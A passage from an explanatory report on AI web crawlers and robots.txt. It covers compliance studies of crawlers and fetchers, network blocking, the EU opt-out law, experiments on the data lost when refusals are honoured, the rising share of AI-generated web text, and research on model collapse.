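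Such tests can only cover crawlers that visit and identify themselves. Two small test sites also contain little that would tempt a company. The results are good evidence that GPTBot and ClaudeBot follow the rules their operators announce, but weak evidence about how much refused text reaches training sets by other routes.

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also tested fetchers, the programs that open a page because a chatbot user has asked a question, by asking chatbots to visit the researchers' sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt. Of 23 outside fetchers that worked through apps in ChatGPT's store, only one obeyed it, and 20 never requested the file.

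The result for ChatGPT is now out of date. OpenAI later removed the wording that had committed ChatGPT-User to robots.txt, as PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, ran tests between September and November 2026. They put pages containing unguessable codes on their own servers, asked AI services about the pages and matched each answer to the server's log. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and the team could not attribute any request for it to xAI. The test sites admitted every crawler, so no fetcher disobeyed a refusal, but a fetcher that does not read robots.txt cannot follow it.

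These results match what the companies announce. Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt, while Perplexity says its user-triggered fetcher generally ignores it. OpenAI justifies its exemption by saying that a person started the request, as with a web browser. Chen and colleagues respond that a browser shows the page to that person, whereas a fetcher passes it to software. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one user's question from a copy of a page fetched for another user, which further weakens the comparison. The publisher then sees one visit, no matter how many people receive an answer.

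The disagreement affects how people count violations. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, reported that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, even when the operator has never promised to obey robots.txt, so its figure for failed refusals can't be read as a rate of broken promises.

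A site may appear in chatbot answers even if a chatbot's fetcher obeys the site's refusal. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different details, such as a different home town for the same invented person. They then questioned 18 chatbots about the sites to see which crawler's version each chatbot repeated. Many repeated details that the sites had given only to search engines' crawlers. Once a search engine had indexed a page, barring AI crawlers or even taking the site offline did little to remove the page's content from the answers. To keep its content out, a publisher would have to leave the search index as well.

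Fetches prompted by users' questions increased more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, Chen and colleagues note. Compliance with robots.txt is weakest for these fetches, so the file works best against training crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, text that ChatGPT-User fetched could end up in training data even though the site had barred GPTBot.

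### Blocking at the network

A site can refuse to serve a crawler instead of asking it to stay away. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first as an ordinary browser and then under two names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. At least 14% blocked visits under the crawler names but not from the browser. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also restricted the names in robots.txt. Some of the sites may have been blocking unfamiliar bots in general, but if even half meant to block AI crawlers, audits of robots.txt miss many refusals.

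Most site owners leave this work to a company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between a site and its visitors. In 2024, Cloudflare's one-click option to block AI bots covered 17 AI crawler names. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting Liu and colleagues could determine, 5.7% had turned it on. According to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations, new data shows why*, Cloudflare added a tool in December 2024 that turns the lines of a robots.txt file into firewall rules, which block crawlers that ignore the file.

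Refusals set by default are also spreading. Cloudflare published new rules for AI traffic in July 2026, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a large network, probably Cloudflare, that now blocks AI agents by default on pages with advertising if the domain is new. Site owners who never considered the matter may lose visitors as a result. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reported, and the drop also appeared in human readers' browsing records.

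Network blocking cannot entirely replace robots.txt. Sites use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI training, but no crawler visits under that name, so a firewall cannot filter by it. A site that wants to stay in Google's search results can therefore refuse the training only through robots.txt.

### The shared training opt-out

The shared signal that Kelley proposed answers the 2024 study's complaint that robots.txt governs crawlers and not uses. In a file that refuses training but offers press releases, it looks like this:

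```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A company that supports the signal looks for this group to decide whether it may train on a page, so a developer that launches a new crawler later can honour the refusal from the first day.

Support for the signal remains voluntary, and the four companies that back it do not include Meta, xAI or ByteDance, whose crawler failed the test described above. The signal also covers only training, so it does not resolve the dispute over fetchers.

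Its reach may depend more on platforms than on individual site owners. Thousands of Shoptet shops already refuse training through Cloudflare's `Content-Signal` line, and Shoptet could add the new group to all their `robots.txt` files in one release. The four companies would then have to decide whether to treat a platform's default as a refusal.

### European law

In the European Union, ignoring an opt-out can be illegal. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, Article 4(3) gives "machine-readable means" as an example of a suitable reservation. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify these reservations and comply with them. The European Commission has been able to enforce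 that duty with fines since 2 August 2026, as Ipregistry's *The EU AI Act Gave Robots.txt Legal Teeth* explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to follow robots.txt when crawling, but Meta refused to sign it.

The law does not settle which signals count. The Commission began consulting on a list of accepted protocols in December 2025 but had not published one by October 2026, according to Lawenda. National rules also differ. Germany recognises only machine-readable reservations for online works, Poland also asks for metadata, and the text of Slovakia's law requires no particular form. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. If other courts agree, a publisher that lists GPTBot and ClaudeBot by name may have reserved fewer rights than it intended,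 and a signal that names the prohibited use would be safer.

In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer is suing the German non-profit LAION over a dataset for AI training. The first court suggested in 2024 that a refusal written as an ordinary sentence on a web page might count as machine-readable. The appeal court called that disputed and said the requirement to be machine-readable is not tied to any particular technology. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

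*Like Company v Google Ireland* was also still pending before the EU's Court of Justice then. In that case, a Hungarian court asked whether training a language model involves reproducing the works, and whether Article 4 applies to it. If training involves no reproduction, developers would need no copyright exception to train, and an opt-out could bind them only when they copy pages to assemble the training data.

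## What models lose and how AI-generated text adds to it

### Training with and without the refusing sites

Researchers can measure what a model loses by training it twice, once on a whole corpus and once without the sites that refuse AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages selected from Common Crawl, and removed every page whose site barred any of about a dozen AI crawlers in January 2025. Those pages contained 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models, one on each version, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 100 billion tokens of training text.

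On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers (about another 4% of the tokens), averaged 42.6. Fan and colleagues conclude that models lose almost no general knowledge when developers obey the refusals.

The filtered model's small lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, in which the model picks which of two nouns fits a sentence. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads 41.4 to 41.1. Neither difference means much. A bigger problem is that models this small score close to chance on several tests. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answer choices per question, the first two models scored 20.8 and 20.2, and guessing would score 20. Scores that close to chance can't show what the missing pages would have taught.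 The easier set of ARC science questions is better evidence, because both models got about 70% right.

The filtered model did noticeably worse on facts taken from tables, lists or databases, and on claims that someone had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites hold many of the web's structured facts, that newspapers help a model resist false claims, and that both kinds of site often refuse crawlers. Removing the news publishers did not make the model worse on political claims or on facts that change over time.

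To see which subjects suffer, the team also took a model trained on filtered data and, in the last stage of training, restored pages from the largest refusing sites in one field at a time. These are the scores after 1.7 trillion tokens of training in total:

| Pages restored | Approximate tokens available | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Health and science claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | n/a | 61.4 | 44.5 |
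| ten news sites | 1 billion | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| nine medical sites | 10 billion | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| six maths and science sites | 1.4 billion | 61.6 | 45.6 |

Only the medical pages made a clear difference. They also supplied about ten times as much text as the news sites, so the amount may explain part of the gain. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, restoring them did not improve the PubMedQA score.

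Fan and colleagues think the losses are small because other sites republish what the refusing sites wrote. They searched the full and filtered corpora for passages of 50 consecutive words or word-parts that also appear on nytimes.com. They found such passages in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and 0.267% in the filtered one, so about three quarters of the overlap survived filtering. Much of it was articles copied onto blogs that allow crawlers. For medicalxpress.com, which reposts university press releases, about nine tenths survived. These results are more reassuring for developers than for publishers, whose refusals do not cover the copies.

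### Scale, freshness and diversity

Longpre and colleagues predicted that refusals would harm models by reducing the amount, freshness and diversity of their data. The experiment mainly tests diversity. The filter lowered the share of news and of science and technology and raised the share of personal blogs, but otherwise barely changed the mix of subjects. The 2024 study expected the share of forums to shrink and the share of shops to grow, but both probably matter less in a corpus chosen for educational value.

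The experiment provides little evidence about scale. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens from a corpus of several trillion, so neither ran short of text. A developer that already trains on every good page it can find would have to replace the missing 8% or train on less text.

The effect of losing recent pages is harder still to test this way. Even the "unfiltered" corpus lacks whatever a site published after it barred Common Crawl, so the filter removed only older pages from such sites. Restoring news pages did not help the models answer questions based on Reuters articles from October 2021 onwards, but many of those articles probably date from before the refusals spread. Missing five years of a newspaper could harm a model much more than missing one year, and a comparison based on January 2025 cannot measure that difference.

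Larger models may also lose more, because they memorise more of their training text. The best evidence that developers can honour refusals at larger scale comes from Apertus, a family of open models built mainly by Swiss public institutions. The developers applied sites' current refusals to old crawls, then trained the first versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports a larger loss of tokens in English than in other languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer 8-billion-parameter model outperforms comparable fully open models on tests of knowledge. Fully open models still trail those whose makers release the weights but not the data. Nobody has trained an Apertus model without applying the refusals, so it is unknown how much of that gap they cause.

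### Who stays open

Models' general test scores could stay level while the sources still available to them became less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, a gap that popularity alone does not explain. Both groups come from Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used, so the two studies are not fully independent. In archived files, the reputable sites' figure rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the misinformation sites' figure rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

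Robots.txt files probably make misinformation sites look more open than they are. When the team requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request but admitted a control visitor. There was thus almost no gap between the two groups in this kind of blocking, though the gap was wider when the team counted only sites that also blocked a second Anthropic name.

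Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues worry about a loop in which models learn from misinformation sites, some already written by AI, and repeat the claims in text that later models learn from. They did not examine training data and do not claim to have observed such a loop.

### How much of the web is AI text

The share of AI text on the web is easier to estimate, though detectors make many mistakes. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran one detector on every page and a second on those containing English, and used pages from before 2022 to learn how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing. After correcting for these errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew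 by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and then by 8.1 points a year.

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. The researchers ranked domains by their position in the web's network of links. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central domains, a group of roughly 900 that includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site. The rate was 27.5% on the least central domains, such as those of hair salons and roofing contractors. It was also higher on English-only pages (32.8%) than on pages without English (17.0%). Government and university domains had a rate of about 6%.

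The 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished, so it overstates how much of the web is written entirely by AI. It also leaves out sites that bar Common Crawl, an omission that made Lawenda's lists undercount refusals too. These sites are disproportionately news sites, which suggests that they carry less AI text than average. If so, the figure is too high for the web as a whole, but it is still a reasonable estimate for the part that developers can get from Common Crawl.

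### A worked example

Refusals raise the AI share of a crawl by removing human pages from it. Take 100 pages in the proportions of August 2026, 76 human and 24 with AI text, and suppose that a fraction *w* of the human pages withdraws:

AI share = 24 / (24 + 76 × (1 − *w*))

| Human pages that withdraw | Human pages left | AI share | Time for AI text to grow as much at 8.1 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
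| none | 76 | 24.0% | n/a |
| 5% | 72.2 | 24.9% | about 6 weeks |
| 28% | 54.7 | 30.5% | about 10 months |

The 5% and 28% are the shares of all of C4 and of its largest domains that the 2024 study found restricted. Applying the 28% rate to the whole web is deliberately extreme. The example also overstates the effect by assuming that the sites that leave have no AI text. Even so, less than a year's growth in AI text has a larger effect than the extreme case.

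Visokay and colleagues' breakdown of the growth supports this. The AI share rose by 21.7 points between December 2021 and August 2026. Increases within the two least central groups of domains account for 15.7 of those points, and only 1.4 came from those groups making up more of the crawl. If central sites had left Common Crawl in large numbers, that 1.4 should be larger. The breakdown would not show a content farm replacing a careful local newspaper of similar rank.

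Counting pages also gives a hospital's treatment guide the same weight as an advertisement. The 5% that withdraw could include most of the current reporting on a region, or the only detailed pages about a rare disease, and the AI share would still be 24.9%. The calculation therefore measures how much refusals dilute human text, but not the quality, freshness or rarity of the pages that are withdrawn.

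### Model collapse

A rising share of AI-generated text matters more if that text makes later models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the name "model collapse" to a decline over generations of models that learn from one another's output. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output loses most of its variety and barely resembles the original data.

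*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die that is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. If no 2 came up, the reweighted die can never roll one. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time, and further rounds can lose more faces but can't restore any. A language model trained on a finite sample of an earlier model's text can lose unusual facts and phrasings in the same way, and it also introduces errors because it learns imperfectly.

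Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text and had it write a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

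Critics replied that nobody throws away the old web whenever a new model appears. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, errors grew from round to round. When the output was added to the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell. Entirely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still led to decline, which shows that the original stories protected the models and the extra volume did not. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so they only stand in for human text.)

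The team also proved this for a simple linear model. If each round's data replaces the earlier data, every round adds about the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, the error added in round *i* is proportional to 1/*i*², so the total stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

Refusals affect only future crawling, so they mostly leave this protection in place but reduce the supply of new human text. A developer that applies refusals to old crawls, as the Apertus team does, also gives up some older text.

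Later work disputes how much the old data protects models. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation prevents collapse but cannot make models better from one round to the next. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that the final model is still poorer than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) says that models may need fresh real data in every round, which refusals restrict. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

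These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" for different things. It can mean that a model stops improving as its data grows, or that its output degenerates into irrelevant text, as in the jackrabbit example. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that in a simple case like the die, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the sample size. Total collapse is therefore virtually no present threat for anything like a web corpus, though rare content can still vanish much sooner.

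*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models of up to 12 billion parameters stayed within 3% of baseline performance when up to 20% of their training data was synthetic, but performance fell by 8–15% when the share exceeded 30%. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 smaller models and found that results depended on the type of synthetic text. When data was plentiful, a mix of one third web pages rephrased by a model and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error level 5–10 times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch did notably worse than ordinary web text when used alone, and still did worse when it made up two thirds of a mix.

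At the growth rate above, AI text would pass 30% of Common Crawl's pages around the middle of 2027. Developers filter the crawl before training, so models will not necessarily get worse suddenly. But the gains Kang and colleagues found may not carry over to the AI text in the crawl, because nobody selected or checked it for training as they did theirs.

### What researchers have measured and what they infer

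According to the compounding argument, refusals leave a higher share of AI text in training data, which weakens the models, and the weaker models' output then makes the web worse for their successors. Researchers have measured the refusals, the growth of AI text on the web and, in small models, the damage from training mostly on other models' output. They have not shown that refusals raised the AI share of any developer's training set. The size of that effect in the example above depends on the example's assumptions.

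The claim that models trained on the real web will decline over successive generations is also an inference. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that formal analyses treat collapse as a single chain, with each model learning from the one before. On the web, thousands of models draw on shared text and add to it. Differences between the models might preserve some variety, or a common error might spread to all of them, and the single-chain experiments cannot show which would happen.

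### Filters, synthetic data and licences

Developers can filter out some AI text before training, but filters catch obvious junk much better than fluent prose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a reconstruction of the FineWeb corpus's filters on pages from crawler traps, which feed unwanted bots endless nonsense. The filters removed all but 3.0% of the pages. Language models write far more plausible text than these traps do.

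The main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in benchmarks it had not trained on, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages. If a developer used it to filter 100 English pages, 33 of which contained AI text, it would leave about 9 of those and 64 human pages, cutting the AI share from 33% to about 12%. It would also discard about 3 human pages. That 4.5% loss is nearly as large as the 5% of C4 that robots.txt restricted in 2024. The loss would be much greater among pages that mix English with another language, because the detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of them. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows mathematically that cleaning data, watermarking AI output and filtering it can each help, but that they fail in some cases.

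Developers can make up for lost volume by generating synthetic data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that rephrasing poor web pages gives competitive results if developers mix in enough good original text, and that synthetic text alone does worse. Rephrasing still needs a source, so a model can turn an old article on a hospital's finances into questions and answers but cannot add the news that the hospital closed last month.

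Licences are the most direct remedy for missing news and specialist material because they restore the refused text, but they help only developers who can pay and publishers who are willing to sell. Free collections are a partial substitute. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Such a collection can supply a lot of older and openly published writing, but not new articles from a newspaper that reserves its rights.
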